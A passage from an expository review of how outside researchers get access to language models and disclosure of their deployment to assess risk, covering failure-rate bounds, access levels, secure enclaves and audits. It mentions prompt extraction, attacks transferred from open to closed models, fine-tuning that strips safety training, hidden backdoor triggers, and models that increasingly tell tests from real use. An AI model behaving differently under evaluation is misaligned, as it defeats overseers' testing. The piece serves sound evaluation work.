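# Researcher access and deployment disclosure in the assessment of language model risk

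## Why outsiders need access and disclosure to judge a model's risk

A large language model is a neural network that a company trains to predict what text comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of AI risk, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Researcher access is the ability of people outside the companies to test these models. Deployment disclosure is information from the companies about which system is in use, where, by whom, how much and with what safeguards. Governments, customers and the public depend on access and disclosure for much of the evidence about how much harm a model is likely to do.

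The *model* is the trained network. Users usually interact with a *system*, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. The *developer* trains the model and the *deployer* puts it into use. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or the roles can be split, as when a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from a developer. An *external evaluator* is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, such as a university group or a government institute.

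Leading developers used to publish more than they do now. In 2018 Google released the weights of its model BERT, the numbers that make up the trained network. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, after first holding back the largest version for fear of misuse. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model through an interface. With GPT-4, in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, architecture and training data. Some developers still release weights, and OpenAI has done so again for smaller models, but many of the most capable models are closed. Researchers could download GPT-2 and examine its internals, but they can study a closed model only through whatever access its developer offers.

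### Risk as a product

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a bottle of bleach. A harm is the bad outcome, such as a burn. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm with how bad that harm would be. By these definitions, a model's tendency to make false statements is a hazard, and the risk depends on how people use the model. The risk is high if they ask it about politics and low if they use it to write fiction.

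For a system in use, one can write this as a product:

expected harm = exposures × failure rate × harm per failure

Exposures are the number of times people use the system in a given period. The failure rate is the share of those uses in which the output breaks a stated criterion, and harm per failure is the average damage that follows. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) multiplies the first two factors, query volume and failure rate, to get an expected number of failures.

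Suppose an evaluator sends a system 10,000 queries, representative of what users send, and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000. If queries fail independently at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* sets it out as the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n when there are no events among n patients and n is above 30.

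Suppose the system handles 100 million conversations a day, each counted as one query. The bound then allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the evaluator cannot tell from the test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 300 million queries without a failure, which is three days of the system's entire traffic.

Even this bound can be too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a trial found none. If the evaluator's grading method catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles. The bound for a subgroup also depends on the number of queries from that subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out about age and sex in drug trials. If 200 of the 10,000 queries came from teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 3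 in 200, or 1.5%.

Small tests can help forecast failures too rare to appear in them. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the developer Anthropic, estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer instead of recording only whether it did. They do this because a query the model refuses on nearly every attempt may still succeed once in a thousand. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

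The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They treat a mismatch as a separate problem, and note that data from a developer's beta test can partly fix it, though not when usage changes over time. Outside evaluators do not have this data.

Suppose the system in the invented example fails on 1 in 1,000 queries of one kind, perhaps questions about mixing medicines, and on no others. The evaluator guesses that these questions make up 1 in 1,000 of all queries, and so includes ten of them in the test. The test will almost certainly find no failures. If the guess is right, the system fails about 100 times a day. If the questions are really 1 in 50 of all queries, it fails about 2,000 times a day, and the test results would not show the difference. Testing therefore gives a failure rate for the queries in the test. To turn that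 rate into a risk, the evaluator has to learn from someone else how many people use the system, in what setting, and which queries are typical.

The same difficulty arises in real measurements. Broadwater, an independent researcher, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on several models and had an automated judge label the 9,000 responses from each model. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses for two of the models, under three definitions of failure.

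| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful output, or failure to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Harmful output, failure to refuse, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma is about 2.5 to 11 times worse, depending on the definition of failure. Evaluators therefore have to say which failures they count before quoting a rate. Which ones should count depends on the setting, since gibberish is a nuisance in a chat window but could be more serious in a hospital. These rates also come from benchmark prompts about safety and security, and most of what people type into a chatbot is about other things, so multiplying the rates by a system's total traffic would not give a realistic number of failures. They should be multiplied by the number of safety and security prompts that users actually send, which would have to come from the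 usage logs.

### What an assessment has to fix first

Derczynski and colleagues propose using Risk Cards to tie an assessment to a particular use. Each card is a short, reusable record of one risk. It describes the risk, lists who could suffer which kind of harm, sets out the conditions for that harm, and gives sample prompts with real outputs. The card for "prompt extraction", in which a model reveals its hidden instructions, shows why the conditions matter. This failure causes harm only once someone outside the company has obtained the instructions, recognised them as genuine and acted on them.

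The assessors first describe the application in concrete terms; the paper's example is a web page that translates whatever the user types into a box. They record the exact version of the model and of the system around it, and the interface they will use for testing, since a chat page and a programming interface may behave differently. They also record parameters such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They then select the cards that fit the application and its likely users.

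Derczynski and colleagues recommend choosing assessors with the expertise to recognise the risk in question, which for stereotypes means members of the group concerned. They also recommend recording the assessors' backgrounds and how long they spend on each card. They say that an organisation assessing its own model has an inherent conflict of interest, which standard methods and openness about the process can reduce but not remove.

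An outsider can complete only part of this list without help. Anyone who opens a public chatbot can describe the application and the interface, but usually cannot see the exact version, the hidden instructions or the temperature. If a company uses a model only for internal work, outsiders may not be able to see even the application.

The case for access and disclosure draws on Derczynski and colleagues' account of what an assessment requires, but it goes further than they do. In their closing sections, they call for careful documentation of risks wherever a model has a large reach or is used in a risky field such as mental health or law, and they add that documentation is no substitute for reducing the risks. They do not call for researcher access or for shared places to test models. They make no demands of policymakers, whom they mention only in the introduction as people who might use the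 cards to set minimum standards before deployment. They also decline to say who should carry out the assessment, and several companies may handle the same model. One may release it, another may adapt it and upload it to a sharing site, and a third may build it into a customer-support tool.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. The failure rate depends on the system as deployed, and the model alone does not settle it.
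2. Developers and deployers hold most of the knowledge about exposure and setting.
3. A developer's own assessment is not enough for others to rely on.
4. Therefore outsiders who want to judge the risk need access to the system and disclosure of its use.

There is direct evidence that a model's risk depends on how it is deployed. When Broadwater changed only the temperature, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% of responses at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The rates for three other models barely changed, so an evaluator cannot assume in advance whether the setting matters. This is a single-author preprint on four models, none of them at today's frontier. Its percentages will not carry over to other systems, though its lesson about method probably will. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) similarly ask for access to every component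 of a deployed system, because the filters and smaller models around the main one help determine what users get.

The claim about who holds the knowledge rests more on how the technology works than on any study. Queries to a closed model run on servers operated by the developer or its cloud provider, and outsiders do not see the logs. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, mentions that developers often keep control of key information. Some rough totals are public, such as the 700 million weekly users, and some companies voluntarily publish usage data. A developer that has released a model's weights may itself know little about how they are used, and then only deployers can supply the missing figures.

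Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons why developers' own assessments are not enough. Developers may misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. They may also fail to find problems, because they have little incentive to look or because the range of possible behaviour is too large for any one team. Outside reviewers have faulted some developers' assessments. Outsiders can also be unreliable. Anderljung and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, whose external auditors missed a continuing fraud, in part because they were not independent of its management. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes any pre-release test less trustworthy, whoever runs it.

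If the premises hold, access and disclosure provide different information, and neither can replace the other. An evaluator with unlimited access but no usage data can measure a model's failure rate but can't estimate how many failures occur in use. Without access, even an evaluator with complete usage data has to rely on the developer for the failure rate. Having both still leaves the harm per failure largely unknown, because the harm occurs outside the system and may affect people who never used it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest getting data from third parties, such as social media companies in the case of disinformation, but such data are scarce. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic evidence of how common or severe they are.

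Anderljung and colleagues also give a reason to limit access. Wider access makes it more likely that a model, or the knowledge of how to build one, leaks to people who would misuse it, and a leak cannot be undone. This argument concerns how to grant access and to whom, but it doesn't address what an evaluator without access can know.

### Any assessment, or a confident one

Outsiders can assess some risks without special access or disclosure. Researchers can probe public systems adversarially without anyone's help, as noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy. A single recorded failure proves that the failure rate is above zero, which is enough for some decisions. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, outsiders can tell the developer to fix it without knowing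 how many conversations it handles.

Showing that a system is safe enough is much harder, and here the conclusion is well supported. If the evaluator in the earlier example, who saw no failures in 10,000 queries, knows only that the system handles between 10 million and 1 billion conversations a day, the upper bound on daily failures could be anywhere from 3,000 to 300,000. This is an assessment, but few regulators could act on it, and it still assumes that the evaluator guessed correctly what users ask. NTIA similarly says that evaluators will often need the company's cooperation to fully assure that a system is trustworthy.

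Developers often use a model inside their own company before they release it. During that time outsiders have no public version to probe, so without access or disclosure they cannot assess the model first-hand.

Anderljung and colleagues call reliable information "close to a necessary condition" for governing these models well, but far from sufficient. This information could come without researcher access, from a government inspector or perhaps from a developer that faced heavy penalties for false statements, although someone would still have to be in a position to detect them. In NTIA's view, the amount of access needed depends on the question. A researcher may need only an application's inputs and outputs to check whether it discriminates unlawfully. One organisation told the agency that auditors would need the means to simulate having a model's architecture and parameters to find out what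 a thief could do with a stolen copy.

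## Degrees of access to a model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes five degrees of access that a developer can grant to a model.

- With *black-box access*, the tester writes inputs, sends them to the model and reads the outputs.
- With *grey-box access*, the tester also sees some of what happens inside. This could be the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input.
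- With *white-box access*, the tester has the whole network: the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would raise or lower a chosen score. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- With *de facto white-box access*, the tester can run any procedure on the model, but only through an interface, and cannot copy the weights. The developer's computers do the fine-tuning or calculate the gradients and send back the results.
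- With *outside-the-box access*, the tester gets information about the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details.

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other four, and its quality varies a lot. The information can be a model card, the short summary that many developers publish with a release, or a complete record of training and testing.

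When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had used black-box access, with little information beyond model cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a similar situation, in which outsiders often get only black-box access and developers decide whether they get any access at all.

### What each degree allows

The table, adapted from Casper and colleagues, lists six methods and the access each requires. The grey-box column is for a tester who sees word probabilities and no other internal information.

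| Method | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Probability-guided search | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-based search | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Study of internal activations | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Further training | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Data review | no | no | no | no | yes |

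A test set is a list of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Broadwater used one to measure failure rates, and anyone who can query a model can do the same.

Probability-guided search looks for prompts that make the model fail, using the word probabilities to check whether a change to the prompt has made failure more likely. A tester can also use the probabilities to detect, often within a few queries, the kind of once-in-a-thousand failure that Jones and colleagues forecast. A black-box tester would probably miss such a failure in 100 attempts.

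Gradient-based search uses a model's gradients to estimate which changes to the input are most likely to cause a failure, so the tester doesn't have to try every change one by one. It works best on images, where a tester can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount. Searches over text need approximations because words can't be adjusted this way. Testers without access to gradients can partly compensate by finding a prompt that makes an open model fail and trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

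Black-box searches mostly find failures triggered by prompts in ordinary language, while gradient-based searches often find failures triggered by strings that look like gibberish. Human testers would almost never think of such strings, and few users would type one by accident. The failures they cause therefore matter more for the risk from determined attackers than for the failure rate in ordinary use, which test sets can estimate without deeper access.

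Casper and colleagues illustrate the study of activations with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. This would be stronger evidence than any sample of conversations. But a classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. A capable model will also usually represent what a user has just said, so a successful classifier wouldn't show that the model panders, because the model may represent the user's politics without acting on them.

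Further training tests for abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. Such tests help assess what thieves could do with stolen weights, and what customers could do if the developer sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

In a data review, the auditor examines the model's training data. Reviewers of widely used public datasets have found hateful and sexual material, including child-abuse material, that others had overlooked. Other outside-the-box information mostly makes testing more efficient. For example, an evaluator who has seen the developer's own test results can test what the developer did not. An evaluator who knows that a narrow group of people rated the model's answers during training can check the model for that group's biases.

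### What safety research needs

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort access by what the researcher does with it. Their taxonomy has five categories:

1. sampling, which means sending prompts and reading answers, and can include seeing the probabilities or changing how the model picks words;
2. fine-tuning;
3. inspecting the model's internals;
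4. modifying them, for example by switching off one component to see how behaviour changes;
5. "meta" access, which covers training data, facts about the model's design and training, snapshots from different stages of training, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Inspecting a model and modifying it are separate categories of access because a researcher can switch off part of a model without seeing the numbers in it. An interface could therefore allow some experiments on a model's internals while keeping them hidden.

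Bucknall and Trager then looked at what access safety researchers had used. They collected 66 papers, starting with publications since 2020 from five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 researchers. In 26 of the 37 papers by company researchers, the team studied only models its own organisation had built. This was true of only one of the 18 academic papers, while ten used open models and five used models through a developer's interface.

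The access required differed by field. Evaluation papers, which measure models' capabilities and safety, mostly required sending many prompts automatically, preferably to several related models. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment, which aims to make models behave as users intend, involved fine-tuning. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, required the most access because researchers inspect and modify weights and activations, and one interviewee said that "you'd need everything". Work on robustness, or resistance to attacks and unusual inputs, relied on fine-tuning and gradients, though the sample had only seven such papers.

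Counting the kinds of access used in published papers is a poor way to measure what researchers need, because a project that nobody has the access to carry out never becomes a paper. The interviews partly make up for this. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access significantly affected which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says *x* stands for a certain word. GPT-4 did this reliably, but outsiders could not inspect its internals. They could inspect those of large open models, but these models struggled with the task, so the researcher doubted that their workings were worth studying.

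Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a writer who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but much of the evaluation work that Bucknall and Trager reviewed was input/output auditing, which counts against the view that assessing risk requires deep access. Their interviewees said that useful work of this sort remained to be done, but thought it important to go beyond it as models became more capable. The finding also describes evaluation in 2023, and evaluators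 may have chosen methods to suit the access they had. It therefore supports only the limited conclusion that outsiders with black-box access can measure much of what a model does, provided they can query it on a large scale. They need more access to explain the model's behaviour or to rule out behaviour that their prompts did not trigger.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build "research APIs", interfaces through which approved researchers' programs can send requests to a model. They ask for better information about each model, word probabilities, the ability to control sampling and to fine-tune, access to families of related models, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat an experiment. They leave out access to inspect and modify a model's internals, which they consider too sensitive while the methods that use it are immature. Their proposal would therefore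 serve evaluators well but would not give interpretability researchers the access they need.

### Depth, information and time

Neither taxonomy includes how much time the tester has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension, alongside model access and model information. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

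One framework divides model information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety measures, and describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure can be a bare assertion. OpenAI, for instance, assured the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Comprehensive disclosure would include the full internal reports and transcripts.

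Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less to evaluate a model can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the chairs of its safety chapter.

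Under the code, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access. The code lists three standards that could qualify but does not specify what each involves in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to one of the standards.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries before release, including to versions without refusal training or filters; the model's written reasoning | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, full access to filters |
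| Information | System instructions, topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | AL1 plus tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | AL2 plus contents of datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
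| Suggested for | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The match with the code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. They also acknowledge that they based the levels on public information, which may not cover everything developers give evaluators in private. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. They know of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

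By this scheme, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less time than even the lowest level, AL1, requires, so AL1's "best practice" is stricter than what a leading developer did in 2025. The scheme also requires the same 20 days for AL1 and AL2, even though the text describes AL1 as allowing "minimal time" and AL2 as offering longer windows.

The names for degrees of access also vary. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. It also puts versions of the model without refusal training there, while AL1 includes them in black-box access. A report that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose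 their access and methods so that others can interpret the results, and a list of actual permissions is more useful for this than a label.

### Two days inside or two months outside

Suppose a developer offers an evaluator a choice between white-box access for two days and black-box access for two months, or about 42 business days. The two-day offer is too short to reach AL1, but the two-month offer reaches it if the developer also provides the AL1 information and versions of the model without safeguards. The two-month offer therefore ranks higher under these levels, but the better choice depends on what the evaluator is looking for.

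Extra time helps little if the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences. At a million queries a day, the evaluator could try 42 million of them in 42 days and would almost certainly miss the trigger. Charnock and colleagues say that backdoors are easier to detect with white-box access, and very hard to detect without it, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. With white-box access, the evaluator might find the backdoor in two days.

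To test whether a model with software tools could break into a company's network, an evaluator has to build a realistic test network, watch the model fail, work out whether it lacked the skill or the test was faulty, and try again. This work needs only the model's outputs, but it takes weeks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reports a similar experience with government testers (CAISI is the American counterpart of UK AISI). By the company's own account, sustained collaboration uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did.

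The information a developer shares also affects what an evaluator can do. Fine-tuning a large model takes carefully configured code and settings, and developers often spend weeks or months working these out, according to Casper and colleagues. In a two-day evaluation, an evaluator who receives the code and settings could start fine-tuning on the first morning, while one who has to recreate them might not complete a single run.

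Deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation, because evaluators who see word probabilities need fewer samples to reach a given precision. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dimensions do not appear to be substitutable, and the two examples support this. The two months of black-box testing would probably be worth more for most of the questions that evaluators now ask, since most of their methods rely on sampling. But failing to find a backdoor in that time would be almost no evidence that the model doesn't have one.

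### Protecting weights and secrets

Developers object that deeper access could leak what they need to protect. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters or train away its refusals. Competitors could copy the model's design or training methods, and attackers could use an evaluator's notes on how to bypass the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

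The objection is strong for access to weights but weaker for forms of access that developers already sell. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, and a vetted evaluator seems unlikely to be more dangerous than a paying customer. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. This is plausible, but they give no figures for leaks by either group.

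Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train the model on them, which would make later results worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that neither current nor proposed arrangements protect both sides' privacy well enough, and that evaluators' privacy has had too little attention.

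**Structured access interfaces** let evaluators study a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators cannot copy the weights file, but the interface's outputs can still reveal a lot about the model. Part of a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so someone who sees enough inputs and results can solve for the weights, as in a set of simultaneous equations. Bucknall and Trager warn that anyone with comprehensive access to activations can infer the weights, at least approximately, without great difficulty. Even word probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture.

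Casper and colleagues think that a small subset of the weights would be fairly safe to share, while some calculations based on the weights would not be, so a rule against sharing weights would block some safe requests and allow some unsafe ones. They suggest a process in which developers could object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. Bucknall and Trager propose tiers, with the most sensitive access only for the most trusted researchers, and a board independent of the company's own research to decide on applications. Providing an interface also takes computing power and engineering time, and gives attackers another possible way in. In 2024 Casper and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to design an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

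**Secure enclaves** protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so each party can check that it is the software they agreed on. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the developer would supply the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator would supply the test questions and the evaluation code. Each can first give the other a mock version of its material to help them write compatible code. Both then upload the real material, and review and approve the code that will run on it.

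The nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used GPT-2, which was already public, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the confidential material. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which transferring the data and computing the results took just over one minute.

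In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. They could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Both accounts come from participants in the evaluation. As OpenMined describes it, the evaluators sent prompts and collected responses, so their tests stayed secret but they had no deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves could also make white-box access safer.

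*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) suggests that secret prompts could also make it easier to run auditing as a business, because auditors could treat them as intellectual property. But secrecy may create a risk, because a developer that cannot see the prompts cannot notice an evaluator misusing a version of the model that has no safeguards.

Trask and colleagues report that the enclave hardware reduces performance by less than 5%. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) identifies encrypted data transfers between a computer's main processor and its graphics chips as the primary bottleneck. It also finds that models with 70 billion parameters (weights) need enclaves on graphics chips, which are expensive, because main processors cannot read from memory fast enough. Developers spread their largest models over many chips, and Trask and colleagues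 warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. In their trial, the evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties had to be online at the same time. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

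**On-site rooms** are the simplest way to give evaluators full white-box access. Evaluators work under supervision at the developer's premises, using the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. A secure room can stop evaluators from taking away a copy of the weights, but they will still remember what they saw. Working on site is more flexible than using an interface, because nobody has to anticipate each experiment and build a function for it. But evaluators have to travel, and someone has to screen and escort them. This would be hard to sustain for a team that tests models from several developers on different continents.

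**Least-privilege accounts** give each evaluator access only to what their task requires. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining them with automatic expiry dates and logs of every file opened and every operation run. These measures limit what a careless or dishonest evaluator, or someone with a stolen password, can reach. They suit planned tests better than exploratory ones, since an evaluator who finds something unexpected may lose testing time requesting new permissions. They also require work from security staff, who may already be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison for each evaluation and following common standards, so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms.

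**Confidentiality agreements** protect information that technical measures cannot, such as an evaluator's memory of a training method. They work by deterrence, since a court can award damages after a leak but cannot retrieve the weights. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses come with formal training, common professional standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest. AI auditing had no widely adopted norms when they wrote, and they were unsure whether, without outside legal structures, developers could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as their own staff. An agreement can also prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on confidential information, which Bucknall and Trager expect them to consider before applying for access.

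## How much each degree of access improves a test

Developers and evaluators spend time and money protecting a model during white-box testing, so it matters how much the deeper access improves the test. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers without correcting the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

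Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the architecture without the weights. The same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so none of these is enough to establish how a particular model behaves, while querying the finished model gives direct evidence.

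Cen and Alur still see a use for access to the training procedure. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts on Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led it to reconsider the weighting.

Black-box access has several reported advantages. It exposes little of the developer's technology, and it lets auditors try situations that have not yet come up. Auditors can run one standard test on models with different designs and keep using it after a developer changes the architecture. The test is also easy to repeat, whereas checking a company's human recruiters for discrimination in the same way would take hours of their time, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

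The two papers disagree less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. The papers differ mainly in where they start. Cen and Alur begin with queries and add access when a particular question requires it, and they think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny.

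### Averages and worst cases

To decide when queries are enough, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, so that the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. Two of their examples, slightly simplified, are:

- group fairness: g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η
- worst-case harm: g(f) = the greatest harm from any input in a given set − η

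Here η is the amount of unfairness or harm that the rule allows.

The fairness requirement concerns averages, which an auditor can estimate by sampling, without knowing how the model works. If a hiring model selects about half the applicants in each group, 1,000 queries per group are enough to estimate the difference in selection rates to within about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 per group to within about 1.4. Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The law concerns rates, so an auditor who knows the makeup of the applicant pool may need only black-box access.

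The harm requirement concerns the model's worst case. If one input in ten million makes the model break the rule, 10,000 random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. The argument about finite queries is therefore strongest here. White-box access partly addresses this problem, because an auditor can alter the model's activations directly instead of searching for an input that would produce them. Casper and colleagues say that if a model withstands such changes, auditors can be more confident about its worst case, though these methods are still under development.

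An audit also needs a starting presumption. If auditors presume that a model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the developer gains by releasing as little evidence as possible, whereas presuming non-compliance gives the developer a reason to offer evidence. Cen and Alur criticise Local Law 144 for requiring "statistically significant" audits without stating the presumption. A statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it, so an audit that presumes compliance can never produce a significant finding that the model complies, however much data the employer provides.

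### Measuring what access is worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much access improves an audit and whether other resources can make up for a lack of it. It replaces the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The probe receives the same information as an auditor with a given degree of access, and learns from examples with known answers.

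The experiment varies three resources: access, data and compute. The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. The next adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels add hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation inside the network), starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe. For every combination, the researchers train the probe 64 times and score it on cases that were not in its training data.

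The results appear as level curves. Like a contour line on a map, each curve joins points of equal value, in this case combinations of resources that give the same score. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to much access and few queries, an auditor who cannot get access could ask for more queries instead. If adding queries never improves the score, this trade is impossible.

**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models are classifiers that sort inputs into yes or no, and the gap ranges from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the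 outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

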